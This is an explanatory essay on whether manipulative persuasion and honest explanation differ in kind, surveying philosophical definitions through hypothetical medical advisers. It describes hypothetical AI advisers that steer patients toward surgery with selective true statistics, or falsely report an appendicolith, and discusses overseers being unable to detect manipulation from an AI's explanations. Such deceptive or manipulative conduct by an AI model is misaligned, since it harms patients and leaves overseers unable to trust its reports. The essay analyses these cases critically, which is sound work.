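# Whether manipulative persuasion lies on a continuum with honest explanation

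## The question and the words it uses

Manipulation is, roughly, influence that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning, without force. Honest explanation is communication meant to give the listener an accurate understanding, whatever they then conclude. Both involve selecting, simplifying and emphasising information, so although most people treat them as opposites, philosophers and AI researchers have asked whether they differ in kind or lie on one continuum. The question now has practical importance because AI systems explain medicine, money and politics to the public, and their own work to the people who supervise them.

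### Five sentences about an appendix

Take an AI system that advises patients in an emergency department. A man of 35 has appendicitis. His scan shows no perforation, no abscess and no appendicolith, a hardened deposit that makes treatment without surgery less likely to work. He can take antibiotics, or surgeons can remove the appendix. Elsorougi and Ahmad (2026), in *Antibiotics versus appendectomy for uncomplicated acute appendicitis*, find no universal winner between the two, so the right choice depends partly on what he cares about. The adviser has five sentences in which to explain it. It could write:

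> Your appendix is inflamed but has not burst. Antibiotics or an operation can treat it. Two out of three people who take antibiotics get through the first year without surgery. After ten years, more than half still have their appendix. In the ten-year trial, 27% of the surgery patients had a complication, compared with 8.5% of the antibiotic patients.

Or it could write:

> Your appendix is inflamed but has not burst. Antibiotics or an operation can treat it. One in three people who take antibiotics has the operation within a year, and 44% have had it within ten years. An operation today makes another attack very unlikely. Across six trials, researchers could not say with confidence which treatment causes more complications.

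Every sentence in both messages is true. Both versions of the third sentence use the same figure, that 33.9% of the antibiotic patients in the six pooled trials had surgery within a year. Both versions of the fourth use the 44.3% who had surgery within ten years in the APPAC trial. The messages use different data only in their last sentences. *Antibiotic strategy holds up long term in appendicitis, trial shows* (2026), an epocrates synopsis for clinicians, gives the ten-year complication rates of 27.4% and 8.5%. In the pooled trials, the rates were much closer, at 8.3% for surgery and 5.4% for antibiotics, and the estimate of the difference was imprecise.

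Both messages also leave out relevant facts. The surgeons in APPAC performed open operations, according to Sensible Medicine's *When does shared decision-making mean recommending ineffective therapies?*, so a patient whose hospital offers keyhole surgery has some reason to discount the 27.4%. Saying in the second message that one in three people "needs" the operation would have overstated the case, because some patients have it for nonclinical reasons, such as worry about a recurrence. That was true of 21% of the patients in another large trial who had early surgery after antibiotics and whose reasons researchers knew.

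Clinicians have also summarized the same ten-year result differently without misleading anyone. The epocrates synopsis calls antibiotics "a durable alternative to immediate appendectomy". In an editor's note to Hilbert's summary of the trial, Clay Smith wrote that 40% or more of patients having to come back "doesn't sound like a rousing success to me".

*What do we know about communicating risk?* describes a study of how choices like these affected decisions by people with high blood pressure. Suppose a drug cuts the yearly chance of a stroke from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100. A doctor can say that it halves the risk (the relative reduction), that it lowers the risk by one percentage point (the absolute reduction), or that 100 people must take it for a year to prevent one stroke (the number needed to treat). Patients in the study would rarely have refused treatment after hearing a relative reduction.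 Refusals rose to 23% with an absolute reduction, 32% with the number needed to treat, and 56% when patients heard their own probability of benefit. The review warns that research on framing consists of a small number of fairly small studies, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the differences between the four descriptions are still very large.

The adviser has to select facts and put one of them first, but that does not make every selection innocent. Some writers argue that because a surgeon describing an operation must first mention either the 90% who survive or the 10% who die, choosing the order on purpose is not manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) has a good counterexample. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so full that he is bound to bump into people, and he uses the crush to bump a rival candidate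 out of the door just as it closes. The fact that he was going to bump into someone anyway does not excuse him for bumping his rival out of the car.

### Defining the terms

Persuasion is any communication meant to change what someone believes, wants or does. This broad definition includes both honest explanation and manipulation. The Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) also treats manipulation as a subset of persuasion, but *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) treats the two as only partly overlapping.

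Rational persuasion is persuasion by reasons and evidence that the listener can examine and reject. An adviser that favours surgery, tells the patient so and argues for it with figures he can question is using rational persuasion. Honest explanation succeeds if the listener understands, whatever he then decides. If the patient understands the odds perfectly and then picks antibiotics, the adviser has explained them well but failed to persuade him.

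Coercion restricts a person's options by force or threat, as when a hospital refuses a patient all treatment unless he agrees to an operation. Much influence falls between coercion and rational persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a case from the medical ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King in which a physician makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient does not take a drug. The patient remains unconvinced that the drug is the best course but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Faden and her co-authors count this as manipulation.

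Deception is intentionally causing a false belief, and true statements can do it. Suppose the man in the emergency department has an appendicolith and the adviser knows it. "Two out of three people avoid surgery in the first year" is still true of antibiotic patients as a group. But among those with an appendicolith, 48.7% had surgery within the year, and the complication rate was 15.0% with antibiotics against 6.3% with surgery. An adviser that quotes the general figure so that he will overrate his own chances deceives him, even though the figure is true.

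Researchers dispute the definition of the remaining term, manipulation. The current working definition in AI policy comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts. The report describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, and contrasts it with rational persuasion, in which honest argument leads people to beliefs they authentically endorse. It acknowledges that this distinction is "contentious" in practice, because researchers do not agree on how to identify harmful manipulation or on where legitimate influence ends.

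The appendicitis case shows why. No patient is fully aware of what a five-sentence message has left out, so on a strict reading the definition covers nearly every short explanation that serves some goal. On a looser reading, it misses familiar cases such as guilt trips and nagging. People subjected to these usually know what is happening, and most would still call it manipulation.

Akbulut and colleagues instead define manipulation as deliberately getting around or weakening a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. This definition fits the guilt trip better, but applying it requires a view of what good reasoning is. It is not obvious, for example, whether a patient's dread of anaesthesia is a bias to correct or a preference to respect. The definition also does not depend on results, so an adviser that frightens a patient into a treatment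 has manipulated him even if that treatment happens to suit him best. The European Union's AI Act, as they describe it, is narrower and prohibits such techniques only where they cause significant harm or are likely to. Philosophers have proposed several other definitions, and some doubt that any definition will cover all the cases.

### What the adviser says and how it chooses

Much of the disagreement about a continuum comes from confusing the adviser's message with the way the adviser arrives at it. The adviser's behaviour space is the set of things it can say or do, as an observer sees them. Here, that is every possible run of five sentences. Its strategy space is the set of rules by which it could choose what to say in each situation, together with the aims behind those rules. If *S* is the set of situations that patients can be in and *M* is the set of messages, a behaviour is an element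 of *M*, while a strategy includes a function from *S* to *M*.

Two hypothetical advisers never state a falsehood. The informing adviser picks the five sentences that leave the patient with the fewest errors about his own prospects. The recruiting adviser works for a hospital that earns more from operations, and picks the five sentences most likely to get him to consent to one. If the patient has an appendicolith, both advisers tell him, in the same words, that nearly half of such patients end up in surgery within a year and that antibiotics bring them more complications, because the most informative facts in his case are also the most persuasive. The advisers therefore occupy different points in strategy space even though they occupy the same point in behaviour space.

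The two advisers act differently with the next patient, who has no appendicolith and badly wants to avoid an operation. The informing adviser gives him figures on both sides. The recruiting adviser sends him the second of the two messages above, as it would to almost anyone without an appendicolith. The patient can't tell which adviser he has, because he has only one message and no scan he can read. An auditor could probably tell them apart, given a few hundred such conversations, the accompanying scans and a list of the facts each message omitted.

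A single honest rule can also produce different messages. The informing adviser may stress the risk of recurrence to a patient who lives hours from a surgeon, and the chance of avoiding surgery to one who lives next door to the hospital. If the two patients compare what they were told, they may wrongly suspect that someone manipulated them.

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong makes the best-known version of the argument from shared behaviour in *How much can value learning be disentangled?*. A perfectly well-meaning AI that wanted to inform a less intelligent person would simplify, leave out even some arguably relevant details, and emphasise whatever helped that person understand. A smart manipulator would do all of this too. Armstrong argues that requiring truth does not help, because a speaker who tells the whole truth can still manipulate a listener through the order of the facts.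 This is a strong point about the behaviours that informing and manipulating share, but it does not yet show that the two strategies are alike. Armstrong considers separating them by whether the listener understands the situation better at the end, but doubts that anyone can measure this cleanly.

### Three meanings of "continuum"

When people say that manipulation lies on a continuum with explanation, they may be making any of three claims.

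The *degrees* claim is that influence can be more or less manipulative, with no sharp line where explanation stops. Armstrong accepts a version of this claim, concluding that there is no boundary but that extreme manipulation does differ from explanation. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen holds a similar view, that cases range from clear manipulation to clear non-manipulation depending on how many typical features of manipulation they have and how strongly they have them.

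The *small-change* claim is that a minor change to how an honestly explaining AI system is built, such as a slightly different training signal, would produce one that manipulates. Some alignment researchers make a claim of this kind about any AI with a good human model, meaning information that lets it predict what people believe, approve of or overlook.

The *look-alike* claim is that an observer cannot tell the explainer from the manipulator.

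These claims are independent, as variants of the hospital case show. In one, the hospital prints twenty leaflets about appendicitis. The first is sober, each later leaflet replaces one more plain sentence with an alarming one, and the last is entirely alarming. Nobody can say at which leaflet manipulation begins, so the degrees claim is true. But any reader can tell the first leaflet from the last, and turning one into the other means rewriting nearly all of it.

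Suppose the adviser is a program with a single switch. In one position it reads out the trial results, and in the other it tells every patient, whatever the scan shows, that he will die tonight without surgery. Flipping the switch turns the explainer into a manipulator, so the small-change claim is true. But the switch has no intermediate settings, and any doctor who overheard the program would notice the manipulation.

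Two advisers can look alike to a patient even if their internal workings have nothing in common. One might be a short script that can only copy out the radiologist's report. The other might be a large AI system with a detailed model of patients' fears and the goal of filling operating theatres, which tells a man with a clean scan that he has an appendicolith. The line between them is sharp, since the scan either shows an appendicolith or does not, and no small edit would turn the script into the large system. The man still cannot tell which of them he is dealing with, though a radiologist could in about a minute. The look-alike claim is therefore incomplete until someone specifies who is looking and what they have access to.

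People often infer one of these claims from another, most easily the look-alike claim from the degrees claim. But the leaflets show that there can be something to detect even where there is no line. The claims also need different evidence. The degrees claim depends mostly on what the concept of manipulation includes. Evidence for the small-change claim would have to come from how AI systems are designed and trained, and evidence for the look-alike claim from tests of what particular observers can detect.

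### Why the question matters for AI

People judge AI systems partly by the explanations those systems give. A patient decides whether to follow the adviser after reading its five sentences, and a doctor may decide whether to keep using it after reading a few dozen. Developers also judge a system by its account of what it did and why. These readers see the system's behaviour and want to know its strategy. If the look-alike claim holds for a given reader, a clear and convincing explanation is weak evidence that the system is honest, because a manipulative system would have produced one too.

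Bengio and colleagues report that manipulation is hard to detect, which makes it hard to prevent through training, monitoring or safeguards. They also expect that measures against it would limit useful educational, emotional and commercial applications. This would make sense if the measures act on behaviour, because teaching also uses selective emphasis and a filter that blocks it would block teaching too. Training a system to state only truths would still allow both of the adviser's messages.

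The three claims point to different remedies. If only the degrees claim is true, regulators can ban the flagrant cases and accept some disputes about the ones in between. If the small-change claim is true, a developer has to retest a system after every change, even a minor one. If the look-alike claim is true of the people in charge, reading the explanations more carefully will not help them. They need evidence that does not depend on what the adviser says, such as a second reading of the scan or a count of how many of its patients returned for surgery within the year.

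## Philosophical tests for manipulation

Philosophers usually define manipulation by proposing a condition and checking it against cases that people already agree on. Guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure and gaslighting (making someone doubt their own judgment) should count as manipulation, while giving a clear explanation or wearing a suit to a job interview should not. A definition that sorts these cases correctly could serve as a test for disputed ones.

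In one disputed case, a surgeon wants her patient to agree to an operation, so she tells him that 90% of patients survive it and does not say that 10% die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear the survival rate. The surgeon has said nothing false, and if her patient can work out the death rate from the survival rate, she has hidden nothing either. A definition of manipulation should settle whether she has manipulated him if he would have refused on hearing the death rate instead.

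The surgeon's sentence is a nudge. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define a nudge as any feature of how options are presented that predictably changes what people choose, without forbidding anything or significantly changing the financial incentives. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is also a nudge. Philosophers disagree about which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

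### Getting around the listener's reasoning

A common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this standard is much too strict for ordinary life, because it covers only influence that produces behaviour without any deliberation. Subliminal advertising and hypnosis would be clear cases if they worked as people imagine. But someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about the decision, perhaps for days. By this standard, the surgeon has not manipulated her patient either, because he also deliberated.

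A looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation. That includes the surgeon's wording, which gives the patient no additional reason to agree. It also includes the candidate's suit, since his clothes on one morning are poor evidence of what he is like at work, and a health agency's photographs of diseased lungs when they teach smokers nothing new. Even asking "how would you like it if someone did that to you?" becomes suspect, because the listener has to imagine a feeling. There are good grounds for widening the idea of reason so that fitting emotions count as rational, but one would then have to say which appeals to emotion are fitting, which is close to the original question.

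*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) avoids this difficulty by asking about awareness instead of rationality. It defines manipulation as a hidden influence on someone's decision-making. Either the target is not conscious of the influence, or the influencer has undermined the assumptions that would normally let the target notice it. It argues that coercion and rational persuasion both leave a person knowing why he acted, whether he obeyed a gunman or accepted a good argument. A manipulated person cannot correctly explain his own action, because it results partly from somebody else's plan, which he does not know about.

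Susser and colleagues compare two groups of friends, each dealing with a woman who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. The first group keeps putting excellent martinis in front of her until she has one. The second group knows that she worries about her weight, and posts articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them, without telling her why. She reads them and stays sober, which she thinks is the better choice. They hold that only the second group manipulated her.

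The articles may all be accurate, and a friend who posted them with no plan in mind would not have manipulated anyone. This makes hidden influence an awkward test for separating manipulation from honest explanation, since people can explain things honestly while keeping their reasons to themselves. Suppose a doctor accurately tells a patient what smoking does to the lungs, but does not mention that the patient's wife asked her to raise the subject. The doctor has a hidden motive, but it is hard to see how she has impaired his decision.

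The better-known objection is that a lot of manipulation is obvious. Klenk collects several examples in *(Online) Manipulation*. In one, from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a woman called Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is dangerous and spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. In another, from Moti Gorin, a man competing with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk. He doesn't hide his aim, and she eventually relapses. Some philosophers have replied that only the influencer's intention has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor the intention.

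Susser and colleagues accept the consequence and deny that such cases are manipulation. If Janice could not resist the guilt, her father coerced her. If she could, she was moved by bad reasons, and the decision was her own. This is consistent, but it is strange to call it coercion when Janice could have gone to New York and suffered nothing worse than a bad conscience. The alternative puts what her father did that weekend in roughly the same class as a calm talk about crime rates.

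Klenk's second argument does not depend on intuitions about guilt trips. Suppose a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it. If manipulation has to be hidden, no manipulation took place, even though the salesman did exactly what he does to everyone else. Klenk thinks this wrongly makes manipulation depend on the buyer rather than the salesman. This argument seems weaker than the first, because "deceive" works the same way. Someone who tells a lie that nobody believes has not deceived anyone, but is just as much at fault. Those who think manipulation must be hidden can likewise say that the salesman tried to manipulate the buyer and failed.

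Whether the surgeon is manipulative depends on what has to be hidden. Sunstein raised the same problem when he asked whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also disclose the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that it need not, because smokers correctly assume that health officials are trying to put them off smoking. If the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the warnings to move people from cigarettes to drink, that assumption would be false and the influence would be hidden.

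A patient normally assumes that his surgeon chooses her words to inform him. This surgeon chose hers to get his consent, so she manipulated him. She could correct this by adding, "I'm giving you the survival figure because I think you should have the operation." Her influence would then be open, so by this definition she would no longer be manipulating him, even if the wording affected him just as strongly.

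### Making the listener reason badly

Other philosophers think that manipulators damage a person's reasoning rather than bypass it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes three versions of this view. Jason Hanna defines manipulation, or at least some types of it, as intentionally using non-rational means that affect the target's deliberation "for the worse". Gorin describes it as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and adds that the target's rationality may be working perfectly well. Massimo Renzo defines it as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. In Renzo's view, the target must be able to think because the manipulator's plan relies on the target's deliberation.

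These definitions fit the intuition that manipulation works against reason, and they don't require anyone to be unaware of it. But it is hard to say which reasons matter. A man who loves smoking has a medical reason to stop, but he may sincerely value the pleasure more than the extra years. If a campaigner frightens him into quitting, she helps him respond to the medical reason but interferes with his response to the reason he cares about more.

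The surgeon's case also raises the problem of choosing a baseline. Hanna's version of the test depends on whether the surgeon's wording made the patient's deliberation worse. The obvious baseline is how he would have deliberated if told that 10% of patients die, but that wording might have distorted his thinking more. He would consent under one description and refuse under the other, although they describe the same facts. Unless the two choices are about equally good by his own values, one of those answers is a mistake, and neither description shows which. If he badly wants the extra years and would have refused in a moment of fright, the survival figure led him to the better choice.

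Renzo's definition may still class what the surgeon did as manipulation, because the patient would then have made the right choice for the wrong reason. It would apply equally to a colleague who quoted the death rate to steer someone away from a pointless operation. Either surgeon could avoid much of this problem by giving both figures.

Trickery accounts are more specific about what goes wrong in the listener's mind. In a 1996 paper, Robert Noggle argued that beliefs, desires and emotions all have ideals. For example, a belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever is most relevant to the choice. On his account, manipulation is the attempt to make someone's mental states fall short of these ideals. Claudia Mills similarly describes a manipulator as someone who knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Iago, who deceives Othello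 into murderous jealousy, is the standard example. Guilt trips also fit if they make people feel more guilt than they should, whether or not the target notices.

The trickery definition separates manipulation from honest explanation more cleanly than the others do. An explainer tries to move the listener's beliefs towards the truth and their attention towards what matters, while a trickster tries to move them away. This difference can hold even when the explainer simplifies. A chemistry teacher who draws electrons as planets circling a sun knows the picture is inaccurate, but it may leave her pupils nearer the truth than they were before. Susser and colleagues describe manipulation in Noggle's theory as adjusting "psychological levers" away from their ideal settings, and on that reading the teacher has not manipulated her pupils.

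Trickery theorists disagree about who sets the ideals. Noggle's 1996 paper and Mills use the influencer's own standards, while Hanna prefers objective ones. Barnhill thinks that ordinary usage is inconsistent on the point. (Her own definition adds that the lapse is typically not in the target's interest.)

The choice of standards affects which real cases count as manipulation. Janice's father believes that a daughter who frightens her parents ought to feel extremely guilty. By his own standards he is correcting her emotions, so on the 1996 theory he does not manipulate her. The surgeon may likewise believe that patients give death too much weight when they hear "10% die", and that the survival figure helps them weigh the risk properly. If so, she is not manipulating her patient either. But she is manipulating him if she thinks the operation is a poor choice for him and quotes the survival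 figure to keep his mind off the deaths.

Werner (2024) objects that an account centred on the influencer must consider whether the influencer's beliefs about the listener's ideal state are valid. The objection seems right, because a sincere fanatic could terrify people while believing that he was only improving their emotions. Objective standards would address this case, but someone would then have to decide, for example, how much a patient ought to dwell on a one-in-ten chance of dying.

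### Pressure, and an attempt to join it to trickery

Peer pressure is a harder case for trickery accounts. Suppose some teenagers tell a friend that they will drop him unless he smokes with them, and they mean it. He believes them and is appropriately afraid of losing them, so he lights the cigarette. Jongepier and Klenk (2022) point out in *Online manipulation* that this kind of pressure works by giving its target a genuine reason to comply. It can therefore succeed without any of his beliefs or emotions falling short of an ideal.

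Michael Cholbi offers a partial reply. When someone wears down a person's resistance, that person may form an intention that does not reflect his considered values, and such an intention could count as faulty in the same way as a false belief. This account fits the case of a parent who gives in to the fortieth request for a phone, but it fits a single credible threat much less well.

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King instead classify influence by how much pressure it exerts, from rational persuasion, which exerts none, to coercion, which exerts the most. Their example of the doctor who will be upset if a patient refuses a drug falls between the two. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver hold that influence becomes manipulative when the influencer stops trying in good faith to convince the other person and starts to engineer agreement. It becomes coercive when the incentives are so strong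 that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to refuse.

Pressure explicitly lies on a continuum, but not the one between manipulation and explanation. It depends on how much worse off the influencer makes someone for refusing, and selecting or reordering true facts does not change that. The surgeon's survival figure puts no pressure on her patient. She would start to manipulate him, in this sense, if she sighed and told him that he was wasting her time. Pressure also fails to explain gaslighting and misdirection. Most of the philosophers who discuss it accept this, and claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation among others. Even that claim needs limits, because a doctor who will not renew a prescription until the patient has a blood test also makes the patient worse off for refusing, and she may only be following a sensible safety rule.

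In 1978, Joel Rudinow covered both kinds of case by defining manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. His definition includes the surgeon if she is counting on her patient's weakness for cheerful wording. A related idea, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Sapir Handelman, maps influence in two dimensions. One runs from rational persuasion to coercion and the other from rational persuasion to outright lying, with manipulation in the space between them. If this is right, a message's distance from honest explanation isn't enough to place it on the map, because we also need to know how far it leans toward coercion or toward lying. Neither proposal explains why people use one word for two such different things.

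In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle tries to supply the missing explanation with his Mistake Account, which defines manipulation as influence that operates by introducing a mistake into the target's mental states or processes. Trickery introduces a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an excessive fear. Pressure produces a different mistake, *akrasia*, or acting against one's own better judgment. A father who buys his daughter a phone to stop the nagging, though he is certain she should not have one, makes this second kind of mistake without having any false beliefs about phones.

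Shlomo Cohen doubts that manipulative pressure works through akrasia, and ordinary examples give his doubt some support. The father might soberly conclude that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone. The patient who takes a drug to stay on good terms with his doctor may have sensibly weighed its side effects against years of awkward appointments. If so, the pressure changed what was best for each of them to do, and each responded correctly. Noggle would then have to identify some other mistake they made or say that they were not manipulated, which would mean giving up Faden and her co-authors' central case.

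The dispute continues. *Manipulation*, an editorial by De Marco and Davies in the Journal of Practical Ethics, introduces an exchange in which Noggle and Cohen each present a theory and respond to the other's. Four more philosophers will comment in an issue planned for March 2027.

The Mistake Account has the same problem with the surgeon case as Hanna's definition. Her patient would answer differently to two descriptions of the same risk, so he is liable to make a mistake, but the surgeon may be causing it or preventing it. To tell which, one would need to know what he would choose if the wording did not affect him, and he may not know that himself.

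### Looking at the influencer

Another way to unite trickery and pressure is to look for what the people who use them have in common. Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice in Aristotle's sense, an excess in something that a person can also do too little. A manipulative person steers other people too much, or in the wrong ways, or for the wrong ends. Someone who would let a drunk guest drive home without saying anything has the opposite vice of steering too little. Charm, lies and nagging can all express the same excess, so all three can count as manipulative.

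But not all excessive influence is manipulation. Someone who keeps offering sound arguments to a friend after she has asked them to stop, about a decision that is hers to make, is trying too hard to influence her but is not manipulating her. A mugger also influences people more than he should, without manipulating them. Baron's idea works better as a description of character than as a test of single acts, and one sentence from a surgeon is not much evidence of her character. An observer would want to know how she treats patients who disagree with her.

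In later work, Baron says that a manipulator must aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about the means, but need not be aware of this. Kate Manne goes further with the example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents look like an attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, but Joan does not consciously intend that. If Joan is manipulating them, a speaker's sincere account of her motives cannot settle whether she is manipulating someone.

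Klenk defines manipulation in terms of recklessness. A manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be to do so. An influencer who believes such reasons exist can still manipulate. Parents and well-meaning nudgers, for example, often care a great deal about whether people have good reasons to eat vegetables, but on this definition they manipulate if they pick a method only because it works.

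Two surgeons could use the survival figure for different reasons. The first has noticed that patients stop listening when she begins with deaths, so she starts with survival to help them take in the rest. She would switch if a trial showed that patients understood the death rate better. The second uses the survival figure because more patients then sign the consent form, and such a trial would not change her choice. Both surgeons say the same sentence, and it may have the same effect on every patient. By Klenk's definition, only the second is manipulating, even if she believes that all her patients need the operation.

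The definition also explains why an overt guilt trip can be manipulative, and it applies to Gorin's counterexample to several of the other definitions. A politician who does not care at all about the environment finds out that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins. The voters have accepted good arguments for a true conclusion, so she has not made them reason badly. Jongepier and Klenk think that she still manipulates them, because she uses them purely as instruments.

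That verdict is open to doubt. The voters can examine her arguments, and the arguments survive examination. Her fault is that she would have used bad arguments if those had worked better. This is an excellent reason to distrust her next speech, but it is less clear that it makes this one manipulative. She is not an honest explainer either, since she does not care whether the voters understand.

Klenk's definition is also very broad. Most selling counts as manipulation, because sellers rarely choose their methods to show buyers their reasons, and wearing a suit to the job interview probably counts too. Klenk accepts this and argues that "manipulation" should not be a term of condemnation. Cohen also denies that manipulation is inherently bad, and considers it useful for smoothing over social friction. Treating manipulation as not inherently bad protects the definition from counterexamples,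 but calling the surgeon a manipulator is then much less of an accusation, and one would still have to explain which manipulation is wrong.

In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) renames carelessness "indifference", because "carelessness" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan with great care. Klenk acknowledges that the definition is still hard to apply and, as a first idea, suggests comparing the method someone used with the one they would have chosen to reveal reasons. A surgeon with that aim would probably have said that 90 of 100 patients survive and 10 die. The difference between that and what the surgeon actually said is some evidence of indifference, though she may just have been in a hurry.

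### Where each test draws the line

The surgeon's sentence alone is not enough to identify her as a manipulator under any of these definitions. Pressure is the easiest to detect from a message, because the words often contain a threat or a reproach. The other definitions require facts about the patient's mind, the surgeon's mind or both.

| Test | Where the line falls | What an observer would have to know about the surgeon's case |
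|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | Effect on the listener's reasoning | Whether the patient deliberated at all |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | The listener's awareness | Whether he realised, or could easily have realised, why she chose the survival figure |
| Failure to track reasons (Hanna, Gorin, Renzo) | Effect on the listener's reasoning, plus the speaker's intention | What reasons he has, how he would have reasoned otherwise, and whether she meant to interfere |
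| Trickery by the influencer's standards (Noggle in 1996, Mills) | The speaker's state of mind | How much weight she thinks he should give to the risk of death |
| Trickery by objective standards (Hanna) | Effect on the listener's beliefs, emotions and attention | How much weight he really should give to it |
| Pressure (Faden, Beauchamp and King) | The message and its setting | Whether she made it costly for him to refuse |
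| Mistake Account (Noggle) | Effect on the listener's reasoning | What he would choose by his own values, and whether he acted against his own judgment |
| Manipulativeness as a vice (Baron) | The speaker's character | How she influences people over many occasions, and for what ends |
| Carelessness or indifference (Klenk) | The speaker's state of mind | Whether she would change her wording if another helped patients understand better |

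## Vague boundaries and the rules drawn across them

None of these definitions classifies every case correctly, and some philosophers have stopped looking for one that does. They think manipulation shades into other kinds of influence, with no boundary between them. Lawmakers and AI companies have still had to write rules about manipulation.

### From one scale to several

The simplest continuum has a single scale. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, arranged the ways of getting someone to act on a spectrum of force, from compulsion through coercion, manipulation, persuasion and enticement to simple requests. He placed the line between forcing people to act and merely getting them to act somewhere in the manipulation or persuasion part of the scale.

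Cohen (2025) argues in *An Elusive Concept* that ranking cases by how hard the influence is to resist puts them in the wrong order. In one case, a gang member stops a man in an alley and threatens to beat him up unless he hands over his shoes. In another, a rich man who likes toying with people offers him a million dollars for them. The offer may well be harder to resist than the threat, yet people normally regard the threat as coercion and the offer as manipulation.

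Even if the cases did fall along a single line, the boundary between manipulation and coercion could be drawn in more than one place. It could be where the pressure becomes irresistible, or where the influencer becomes mainly responsible for the choice. Cohen sees no reason why these two points should coincide. For example, a teenager may be unable to resist a dare from a girl he adores and still deserve most of the blame for what he does.

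Sapir Handelman's map does better because it has separate axes for coercion, lying and how much control the influencer gains. A misleading remark can then be high on one axis and at zero on another. But Handelman also describes manipulation as a "weird mixture" of persuasion, coercion and deception. Cohen complains that this description doesn't specify which mixtures count, or whether more of one ingredient means less of another.

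Felicia Ackerman lists features that people associate with manipulation, including deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, unethical conduct and playing on non-rational impulses, and argues that none of them is necessary or is enough by itself. She calls this "combinatorial vagueness". "Tall" is vague only about how much height is enough, while "manipulation" is also vague about which combinations of features are enough.

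### Ten features and no boundary

Cohen develops this idea furthest, treating manipulation as a cluster concept, like "game". Chess, patience and tag are all games, but it is hard to find a feature that all games have and nothing else does. In *Manipulation: The Anatomy*, a chapter of his 2025 book, he lists ten features that contribute to manipulation. An influence with more of them is closer to the prototype, but none is required.

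A family loan shows how the features build up. Nell's car has broken down, and she asks her brother Owen to lend her £800. So far this is a simple request.

Two of Cohen's features concern her intention. Its *kind* changes if she stops caring what Owen thinks and sets out to make him pay. Its *intensity* grows if she spends a week planning the conversation. She *gets into his head* when she figures out he still feels guilty about missing their father's funeral, and *exploits a vulnerability* when she mentions the funeral just before asking for the money. If she also waits until midnight, when he is too tired to work out what he can afford, she *bypasses his rational control*. Her influence is *not transparent* if she lets him think the funeral came up by chance.

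The remaining features concern the results and the setting. The *effect on the target* is worse if the loan leaves Owen overdrawn. Nell acts *for her own sake* if the money is for her car, but not if she is getting Owen to pay for his own dental treatment. He becomes a *pawn in her plan* if she means the loan to get him used to paying, so that he will guarantee her mortgage in the spring. Finally, influence stands out more when people have a *low expectation* of it. Owen does not expect his sister to push him the way customers expect a car dealer to.

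Most of these features also come in degrees. Owen can be slightly tired or exhausted, and Nell can plan for a minute or a month. Thousands of possible conversations lie between the simple request and the midnight scheme, each differing from the next by one small detail, and nobody could say which detail turns the request into manipulation. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, holds that observers begin to perceive manipulation once enough has changed. They see one person operating another like a machine, which Cohen calls "mechanification."

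This account can classify some cases that are difficult for the definitions. In one of Cohen's examples, a passer-by asks a grumpy man called Smith whether the street leads to the market. Smith knows the answer but says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. He has lied and caused a false belief, but Cohen thinks he has not manipulated the passer-by, because he has no interest in the passer-by's mind and no plan for him. In another example, a beggar watches a family until they go into an expensive chocolate shop, then asks the father for money in front of his children. The father gives, which is right by his own values. He has made no mistake and the beggar has not lied, but Cohen still counts this as manipulation, because the beggar studied his target and asked when it was hardest to refuse.

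Some readers will see only good timing in the chocolate shop. Cohen accepts that people can reasonably disagree about such cases, and because the final judgment rests on perception, nothing in the list of features could show who is wrong. That may be a fair description of how people use the word, but it doesn't much help a judge or an engineer who needs a verdict.

A poor example of a category can also belong to it fully. A penguin, for instance, is a very untypical bird but still entirely a bird. Nell's one remark about the funeral might likewise be untypical but still fully manipulation. In work on the psychology of vague concepts, Hampton defends a threshold model that derives judgments of both typicality and membership from similarity to a prototype. On this kind of model, a penguin is far enough past the threshold to be fully a bird, and borderline cases lie in a band around the threshold.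 If manipulation works the same way, a long continuum from typical to untypical cases could contain only a short stretch of doubtful ones.

### What follows from having no sharp line

Manipulation and explanation may really differ even if nobody can draw the line between them. Some people conclude otherwise, but the same reasoning would imply that nobody is bald. A man with 100,000 hairs on his head is not bald. If removing one hair never makes him bald, he is still not bald after losing all 100,000 one at a time.

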